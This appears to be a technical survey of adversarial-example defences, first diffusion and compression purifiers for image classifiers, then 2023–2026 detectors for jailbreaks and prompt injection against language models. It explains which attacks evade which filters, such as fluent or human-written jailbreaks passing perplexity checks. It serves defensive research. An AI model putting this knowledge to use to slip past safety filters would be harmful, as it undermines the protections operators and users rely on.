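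Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also attacked an idealized Defense-GAN, in which a perfect search would return unchanged any image the generator can produce. They therefore looked for a $z$ whose image resembles the original but gets the wrong label, and found such images on MNIST. The real search is imperfect and alters these images too, so they attacked the full system with BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time.

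### DiffPure: add noise, then remove it

Diffusion models gave purification a much better generator. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which works like this:

1. Choose a noise level $t^*$ between 0 and 1. They used 0.1 for most CIFAR-10 tests and 0.15 for ImageNet.
2. Shrink the pixel values of the input $x_a$ slightly towards mid-grey and add Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

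$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon$$

3. Run the diffusion model backwards from $t^*$ to 0. Each small step moves the image towards more probable images and adds a little fresh noise.
4. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The factor $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t^*$ rises. With the usual noise schedule, $t^*=0.1$ adds noise with a standard deviation of about 41 brightness levels out of 255, while an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change each value by at most 8 levels.

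Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and adversarial images get steadily closer as noise is added to both, but their theorem doesn't establish how close they are at a particular noise level. If an attack changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels, the perturbation has a length of about 440 levels. DiffPure's noise has a standard deviation of only 41 levels in the direction of the attack, as in any other direction. The noise is therefore much larger than the change to each value, but the perturbation as a whole still shifts the image by about ten standard deviations. DiffPure still needs the diffusion model to recognize the pattern as unnatural in a photograph, and an informed attacker can search for a pattern that the model will keep.

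More noise makes that search harder, but it also destroys content. The diffusion model must then fill in what is missing and may turn an image of a cat into a convincing dog. On CIFAR-10, raising $t^*$ from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.0% to 89.0% but raised accuracy under a combined BPDA and EOT attack from 77.4% to 81.4%. At still higher noise levels, accuracy under attack also falls.

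Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure had 70.6% robust accuracy against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 65.2% for the best network of the same type adversarially trained without extra data. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure with a ResNet-50 reached 40.9%, compared with 37.9%. They measured these figures on 512 images because the attack was slow.

DiffPure also worked better against unfamiliar attacks. A network trained against $L_\infty$ perturbations had 4.8% accuracy when the attacker slightly warped the image instead, while DiffPure had 55%. An adversarially trained network learns to resist a particular kind of perturbation, but DiffPure's diffusion model is trained without any attacks.

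When they removed the randomness from the reverse process, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. They took this as evidence that randomness protects the classifier. The drop should have raised doubts, because it could also mean that the attack handled the randomness poorly. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) raises this concern about evaluations of diffusion purifiers in general.

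### Better attacks on diffusion purifiers

A proper attack on DiffPure needs the gradient through the whole reverse process, and computing it directly takes memory that grows with the number of steps. Nie and colleagues avoided this by solving a second equation that recovers the gradient without storing the intermediate images. The recovered gradient is accurate only if the numerical errors are small. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of earlier attacks on diffusion purifiers to memory use, randomness, and vanishing or exploding gradients.

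Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used PGD with more direct gradients, averaged over the defence's randomness. This reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.6% to about 47%. *ADBM* (2024) computes the full gradient by storing some intermediate results and recalculating the rest, and reports robust accuracy for DiffPure of 45.8% with 100 reverse steps and 41.0% with ten. DiffPure therefore went from about 5 percentage points above the best comparable adversarially trained network to about 20 below it.

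Lee and Kim also proposed a purifier that adds noise gradually over several rounds. On ImageNet at 4/255, they reported 42.2% accuracy for it and 38.7% for DiffPure, whose accuracy fell much less there than on CIFAR-10. But Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Keep It Real* that Lee and Kim tested their purifier only with the attack that had beaten DiffPure. In a small test Räber and colleagues ran, PGD with a budget of 8/255 reduced the purifier's accuracy to about 20%.

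### Compression that invents detail

Räber and colleagues mainly studied purifiers that compress an image and then decompress it, which takes less computation. Compression discards fine detail, which may include the perturbation. The older compression methods did badly. On ImageNet at 4/255, 400 steps of PGD reduced accuracy with JPEG to 0.3%.

One learned compression model, Hyperprior, kept 79% accuracy under the same attack. Accuracy was just as high when the researchers replaced the purifier's gradient with random numbers, so the real gradient had not been helping the attack. They then trained another network to imitate Hyperprior and used that network's gradients instead. This attack reduced accuracy to 1% in only ten steps.

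The more robust models were trained for realism, meaning that their output as a whole should follow the distribution of natural images. Where compression has removed the texture of some leaves, such a model generates plausible new leaves. CRDR, a model with adjustable realism, had 19.2% robust accuracy after 400 steps at the high setting and 7.7% at the low setting. Part of this gap exists because high realism also gives better accuracy on clean images (62% compared with 46%), but the high setting also kept a larger share of its clean accuracy, 31% compared with 17%.

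Räber and colleagues conclude that realism provides real robustness and doesn't just mask gradients, and their evidence supports a modest version of this. Accuracy at the high setting fell from 36.1% after ten attack steps to 23.3% after 50 and 19.9% after 200, but fell by less than one more percentage point by 400. The remaining 19% therefore doesn't depend on stopping the attack early, though a different attack might still lower it.

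They also describe CRDR's robustness as comparable to diffusion purifiers', based on ten steps of PGD for each. CRDR lost nearly half of its ten-step accuracy when the attack ran longer. The diffusion purifiers' accuracies of 38.7% and 42.2% could fall in the same way, but few people will run the longer test at over an hour per 100 images for Lee and Kim's purifier.

### Diffusion purifiers in 2026

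*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) addresses both the running time and the limit on noise. It adds much more noise than DiffPure, then repeatedly corrects the image during the reverse process so that it ends up within a set range of distances from the input, because a closer image might keep the perturbation and a more distant one might show something else. Its faster diffusion model takes 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card, compared with 47 seconds for Lee and Kim's purifier.

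Nguyen and colleagues report 44.2% robust accuracy for NADD on ImageNet at 4/255 and call this a record for both purification and adversarial training. It can be a record only among classifiers of similar size, because larger adversarially trained networks on the RobustBench leaderboard had passed 55% by 2023. The figure also comes from AutoAttack, which had overestimated DiffPure's robustness, and no well-known independent study seems to have tested NADD yet.

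An attacker may not need to know which purifier a system uses. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran PGD against a simple diffusion purifier, averaging over its randomness, and tested the resulting images unchanged on eight other purifiers. At a budget of 4/255, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. Three of the eight were an averaging filter, Gaussian noise with a filter, and JPEG. Even if the attack beat those three every time, it beat the five diffusion purifiers, including DiffPure, about 69% of the time, assuming each purifier counts equally in the average.

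Switching between purifiers at random would therefore give little protection. The attacker knew the classifier, which was the same throughout, so the result shows only that hiding the purifier isn't enough. Wang and colleagues expect detectors to share fewer weaknesses, because each works like a separate two-class classifier. They didn't test this, and Carlini and Wagner had already beaten several detectors in 2017 with adversarial images made using substitute models.

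### Correcting only what looks suspicious

Purifying every input lowers accuracy on clean images, so some defences purify only the inputs they flag. Zhang and colleagues' DDAD flags and purifies whole batches, while *DAD* handles single images. *DAD* was designed for a defender who has a trained classifier but not its training data, perhaps for privacy reasons.

Nayak, Rawal and Chakraborty first train a detector on clean and adversarial images from an unrelated dataset. They then adapt it to unlabelled test images, pushing it to make confident decisions while flagging about half the images overall. For each flagged image, they choose how much high-frequency content to discard. Discarding more removes more of the attack but also more of the information the classifier needs.

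On CIFAR-10, the detector identified 91.4% of adversarial images, and correction raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 37.4%. Accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.02 percentage points. These attacks targeted only the classifier. An attacker who knew about the correction could put the perturbation in the low frequencies, which the defence keeps. The method also encourages the detector to flag half of the images, which is a poor fit for most deployed systems because nearly all their inputs are clean.

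### Nine defences that optimise at test time

Many other defences solve a small optimisation problem for each input, either to purify it or to adjust the network's parameters or activations. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-evaluated nine of them on CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 (2/255 in the second row). The "static model" is the same classifier without the defence.

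| What the defence does | Earlier figure | Re-evaluation | Static model alone | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lets activations settle at a stable point | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Corrects the activations in each layer | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Alters the input to weaken the current prediction | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Alters the input to strengthen the current prediction | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
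| Makes predictions agree across altered copies | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Takes one gradient step on a learned objective | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Makes the input look clean to a discriminator | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Restores structure using comparisons with other images | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Adds noise, then removes it with a learned score | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

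The earlier figures come from the original papers, except in the second row, where Croce and colleagues repeated the designers' test and got 34.5% instead of the claimed 50%.

They concluded that none of the nine significantly improved on static defences. Of the five classifiers that were already robust, four became weaker with the defence and one stayed the same. Räber and colleagues later added CRDR to 11 of the most robust networks on RobustBench, and all of them became less accurate. The defence in the last row, a forerunner of DiffPure, made the only large gain over an unprotected classifier, but adversarial training gives much better accuracy without the extra computing time.

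The defence that strengthens the classifier's current prediction can't correct mistakes, because it doesn't change the answer. It can still appear to improve robustness, because it flattens the loss and leaves gradient attacks with little gradient to use. When Croce and colleagues used an attack that uses only the predicted label, they got the same result, 66.6%, with and without the defence.

Two other papers had run AutoAttack on the static model and tested the resulting images on the full defence. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, which it often does against a robust model, so most of the "adversarial" images were clean. For the defence in the first row, keeping the altered images even when they hadn't fooled the static model lowered the measured accuracy from 60.9% to 52.2%.

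Croce and colleagues still considered the approach promising. They recommended that designers transfer attacks from the static model, try attacks that need only labels or scores, and then attack the full defence with the best gradients available. These checks would have exposed most of the inflated results in the table.

One later method avoids optimising at test time altogether. Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, look at the directions along which clean training images vary in the last hidden layer. For direction $u_i$ and class $c$, they compute

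$$s_c(u_i) = \lambda_i\,(\beta_c^\top u_i)^2$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variation along that direction and $\beta_c$ contains the output layer's weights for the class. They keep the directions with the highest scores for each class and discard the rest, so an attacker can no longer use directions that matter little for clean images. Since this only changes the output layer's weights, classifying an image takes no longer than before.

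Singh and colleagues report consistent gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including for leading models on RobustBench. Standard attacks work on the modified network without adjustment, so these gains are easier to check than those of the nine earlier defences. But the network is again a fixed function, so it lacks the ability to adapt to each input that was supposed to make test-time defences stronger.

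## Detecting adversarial prompts to language models, 2023 to 2026

Most of the defences described so far protect image classifiers. In 2023, researchers began to apply the same idea to prompts, the text that people give to large language models such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets past this training. That year, Zou and colleagues published a program that produces jailbreaks by adding an optimised string of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a request. These suffixes usually looked like gibberish, so a model of ordinary text seemed likely to be able to detect them.

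The perturbation budget has no clear counterpart for prompts to language models. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) point out in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that nobody inspects prompts by eye, so an attacker has little reason to keep a change small. They propose limiting the attacker's computing effort instead. Tramèr's theorem relates robustness at one distance to robustness at another, so it helps little against an attacker who may write anything.

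### Perplexity

A language model predicts text one token at a time, giving a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicted a particular text. For tokens $x_1, \dots, x_t$ it is

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

Suppose each word in the text "see you tomorrow" is one token, and a model gives the three words probabilities of 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. The perplexity would be the same if each word had been one of four equally likely options. If the last word is "saxophone" instead, with a probability of 1/4,000, the product is 1/64,000 and the perplexity rises to 40.

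Because perplexity is an average, a long request can hide a short, strange suffix. If 100 ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 20 and a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 3,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 46. A windowed filter avoids this by splitting the prompt into short chunks and using the highest perplexity among them.

### Gibberish and harmless oddities

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, measured the perplexity of prompts with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They generated 1,407 prompts with Zou and colleagues' program. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, and all were above 200 except some whose suffix was still the program's placeholder text.

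They compared these with about 175,000 ordinary prompts, some of which had ten times the perplexity of the attacks. The high scores came mainly from single words and short phrases, especially those containing code, mathematics, misspellings, odd symbols or words from other languages. A one-token message such as "yes" makes sense as the answer to a question, but it has no perplexity under GPT-2 because there is no earlier token to predict it from.

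Prompts with an adversarial suffix are fairly long, while the harmless prompts with the highest perplexity are mostly very short. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on perplexity and length. On test data it caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks, and their reported scores imply about one false alarm among some 26,000 ordinary prompts. This is far better than a perplexity threshold alone, but they trained the classifier on examples of one attack and on ordinary prompts from the same collections as the test data.

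Jain and colleagues used the protected model's own probabilities to filter prompts, checking either the whole prompt or chunks of ten tokens. They tested both filters on five open models. At most 1% of the optimised suffixes passed either filter. The whole-prompt filter also flagged an average of 6% of the harmless instructions in AlpacaEval, a standard test set. The windowed filter flagged an average of 9%, ranging from 2.5% to 16% depending on the model. Jain and colleagues considered dropping one in ten ordinary queries untenable, and suggested passing flagged prompts to another defence instead, such as having a second model paraphrase them.

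*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) raises the same problem for Google's models. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email or other document that the model will process. Emails often contain web addresses, code or mathematics, which naturally have high perplexity, and there may be no single threshold or window size that suits every topic. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* proposes judging each token separately, taking its neighbours into account.

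### When the suffix is readable

Later programs produced more fluent suffixes. To test detectors on these, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, collected 1,012 attacks from five families and chose 1,012 harmless prompts to match the perplexities of the more fluent attacks. Half of the harmless prompts came from a multilingual set of questions. Whole-prompt perplexity then had an AUC between 0.46 and 0.51 on six models, no better than guessing. The matching guarantees a result like this, so it doesn't show how well perplexity would work on everyday traffic, but it does allow a fair test of other detectors without differences in whole-prompt perplexity to help them. The best windowed filter for each model had an AUC between 0.77 and 0.91.

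Their own detector looks for a lasting change partway through the prompt. At each token it computes the entropy $H_t$, which measures how uncertain the model is about what comes next. It then standardises the entropy using its median $\mu$ and typical spread $\sigma$ over the system prompt (the operator's fixed instructions, which come before the user's message) and keeps a running total:

$$Z_t = \frac{H_t-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1}+Z_t)$$

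The detector raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 5, one very uncertain token with $Z_t=4$, followed by ordinary tokens slightly below zero, never triggers an alarm, but seven tokens in a row with $Z_t=0.8$ do, because their total is 5.6.

On Llama-2-7B, this raised the AUC from 0.77 for the best windowed filter to 0.88, though the windowed filter did better on one of the six models. The improvement came from the running total rather than from entropy. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues instead kept a running total of each token's negative log probability, the quantity that perplexity averages, the AUC rose to 0.92. But at the threshold they used for Llama-2-7B, about a fifth of the flagged prompts were harmless, which implies that the detector flagged roughly a fifth of the harmless prompts in this deliberately difficult set.

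### Unusual text and harmful text

All of these attacks have a machine-made suffix, but a person can also write a harmful request or a jailbreak in ordinary prose. Alon and Kamfonas tested their classifier on 23 human-written jailbreaks, which had perplexities similar to those of ordinary text, and it caught none of them.

Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a list of harmful requests in plain English, so that the filter would respond only to the adversarial suffixes. About 6% of the harmless AlpacaEval instructions were above this threshold. Any threshold low enough to catch even one of the harmful requests would therefore also have flagged those instructions.

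A better language model wouldn't solve this, because a fluent harmful request is probable text. Such requests are also part of normal traffic, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues cite estimates that 3% to 10% of the inputs in large deployment logs are toxic or unsafe. If a defender fits a probability model to real prompts without removing these inputs, the model will treat them as normal.

A defender checking for adversarial photographs wants to know whether someone has tampered with the input, and unusual pixels can be evidence of that. Defenders of language models usually want to know what the user is asking for instead. A harmful request doesn't need any tampering, and strange text is often innocent.

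### Anomalies in the model's activations

Some researchers have looked for anomalies in the language model's activations instead, as others did with image classifiers and with images given to vision-language models. The activations might reflect what a request means as well as how it is worded. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) describes several anomaly scores, all based on trusted data. One is the Mahalanobis distance from the average activations. Another, the local outlier factor, compares the density of points around a new input's activations with the density around their neighbours. A third counts the sparse-autoencoder features that are active on the new input but were never active on the trusted data.

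Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, measure how the activations change between layers. Let $\delta_\ell$ be the change from layer $\ell$ to the next at the last token of the prompt. The layer's score is

$$s_\ell = \left\|\frac{\delta_\ell-\mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}\right\|_2$$

where $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ contain the mean and spread of each component over 200 clean prompts. A Mahalanobis distance then combines the scores from all the layers. The detector needs no examples of attacks, and it finishes before the model writes anything. Min and colleagues set the threshold for a false-positive rate of 10% and tested four models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters:

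| Input | Share flagged, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks using role-play templates | 92–100% |
| Jailbreaks with optimised suffixes | 65.5–99% |
| Jailbreaks using softer role-play | 62–100% |
| Plain harmful requests | 27–92% |
| Clean prompts in the jailbreak tests | 13–22% |
| Text instructions hidden in emails or programming questions | 100% |
| Malicious code hidden in emails | 100% |
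| Malicious code hidden in programming questions | 43–100% |
| Clean prompts in the hidden-instruction tests | 13–19% |

Unlike a perplexity filter, this detector flags many role-play jailbreaks written in readable prose. But a service that refused 13% to 22% of clean prompts would be unusable, especially since nearly all prompts are harmless. Min and colleagues attribute the excess over 10% to the small calibration sample. Chance in a sample of 200 shifts the rate by only about two percentage points in either direction, so it is unlikely to explain 22%. The calibration prompts are also scored using their own means and spreads, which probably makes them look more typical than new prompts. The detector needs calibration prompts from the setting where it will be used, since a general set of instructions didn't work for emails or programming questions.

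The results for hidden code suggest that the score still depends on how unusual the input is. The detector caught all the code hidden in emails, where code is out of place, but on one model it caught only 43% of the code hidden among programming questions. It caught more on the larger models. Jailbreaks also stood out most in the earliest layers, which Min and colleagues attribute to unusual patterns of tokens.

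Plain harmful requests are a better test of whether the score responds to meaning. The detector flagged 27% of them on Llama-3-8B and 92% on Qwen2.5-14B, and Min and colleagues conclude that the larger model distinguishes harmful content. But the 200 calibration prompts may have contained little about weapons or crime, in which case anything on these subjects would have looked unusual. One could test this by measuring how often the detector flags harmless questions about the same subjects, such as a student's question about the history of chemical weapons.

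Jailbreaks can leave only faint traces in a model's activations, and detecting them can depend on the choice of layers and tokens. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that the average size of the activations is broadly similar for harmless prompts and jailbreaks, with consistent differences only in particular places. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) finds that jailbreaks lie closer to malicious prompts in the early layers and move towards harmless ones in the later layers. It therefore describes a detector that looks for unusual paths through the layers instead of relying on a single layer. *SALLIE* (2026), a detector developed with both jailbreaks and harmless inputs, was designed for a false-positive rate of at most 0.1% using the activations at the last token. Averaging over all the tokens of a text prompt instead raised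 the rate above 80%.

Two other methods change what the detector measures. *TrajGuard* (2026) tracks the Mahalanobis distance from harmless activations as the model generates its answer, which gives it evidence the prompt alone doesn't contain. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) train a module to separate the goal of a request from its framing, then look for anomalies in the framing. They designed this for fluent jailbreaks that disguise a harmful goal, and they report better detection across several model families. An unusual framing can also be innocent, as when a novelist asks for help with a scene.

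### Filters trained on harmful and harmless requests

The alternative is to train a filter on examples of both kinds. An ideal filter of this type would compare how probable a prompt $x$ is among harmful requests with how probable it is among harmless ones:

$$\log\frac{p(x\mid\text{harmful})}{p(x\mid\text{harmless})}$$

Suppose a recipe in Finnish has a probability of $10^{-200}$ among harmless prompts and $10^{-206}$ among harmful ones. A perplexity filter may flag it because both probabilities are tiny for a text of its length. The ratio of the two probabilities shows that the recipe is a million times more likely among harmless prompts than among harmful ones. Anything that makes the text equally rare in both groups, such as being in Finnish, cancels out of the ratio.

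Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trains filters of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 more refusals, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced both figures with a two-stage system. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's activations, checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse. In a month-long trial on real traffic, in which its decisions didn't affect users, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of these may have been harmful, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of queries.

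The probe uses the same kind of information as the anomaly scores, but it is trained to pick out the differences that matter. It still flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Its 5.5% rate is close to the false-positive rate of Jain and colleagues' whole-prompt filter, but a flag from the probe leads only to a second check. The comparison with anomaly detectors isn't entirely fair, because Anthropic's filters cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An anomaly score isn't limited to particular harms, so it could in principle catch an attack that nobody had thought to include in the training data.

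*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes HERALD, a classifier that uses how a prompt's activations change from layer to layer. On seven sets of harmless prompts, it wrongly flagged an average of 1.1% to 1.4%, depending on the model. It flagged none of the code or mathematics prompts, which are two of the main causes of false alarms for perplexity filters. Its highest false alarm rate was 6.1%, on a set of general instructions.

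Trained filters usually require more computation than measuring perplexity. Alshaalan and Rodrigues measured about half a second per prompt for two versions of Llama Guard, a separate language model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. On a stream of 17,297 prompts, of which 724 were attacks, the older version caught 85% of the attacks and the newer one 67%. The precision figures imply that the older version flagged about 1.1% of the harmless prompts and the newer one about 0.7%. When only prompts with a high entropy score went to the older version, it ran 42% less often with no loss in F1. However, all the attacks in this stream had optimised suffixes. A harmful request in plain prose might score too low to be sent to Llama Guard, and the system would then depend on the protected model to refuse it.

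Attackers have often weakened defences based on perplexity, anomalous activations or trained filters by adapting to them. However, the best recent trained filters have held up much better than earlier ones in long, organised tests.
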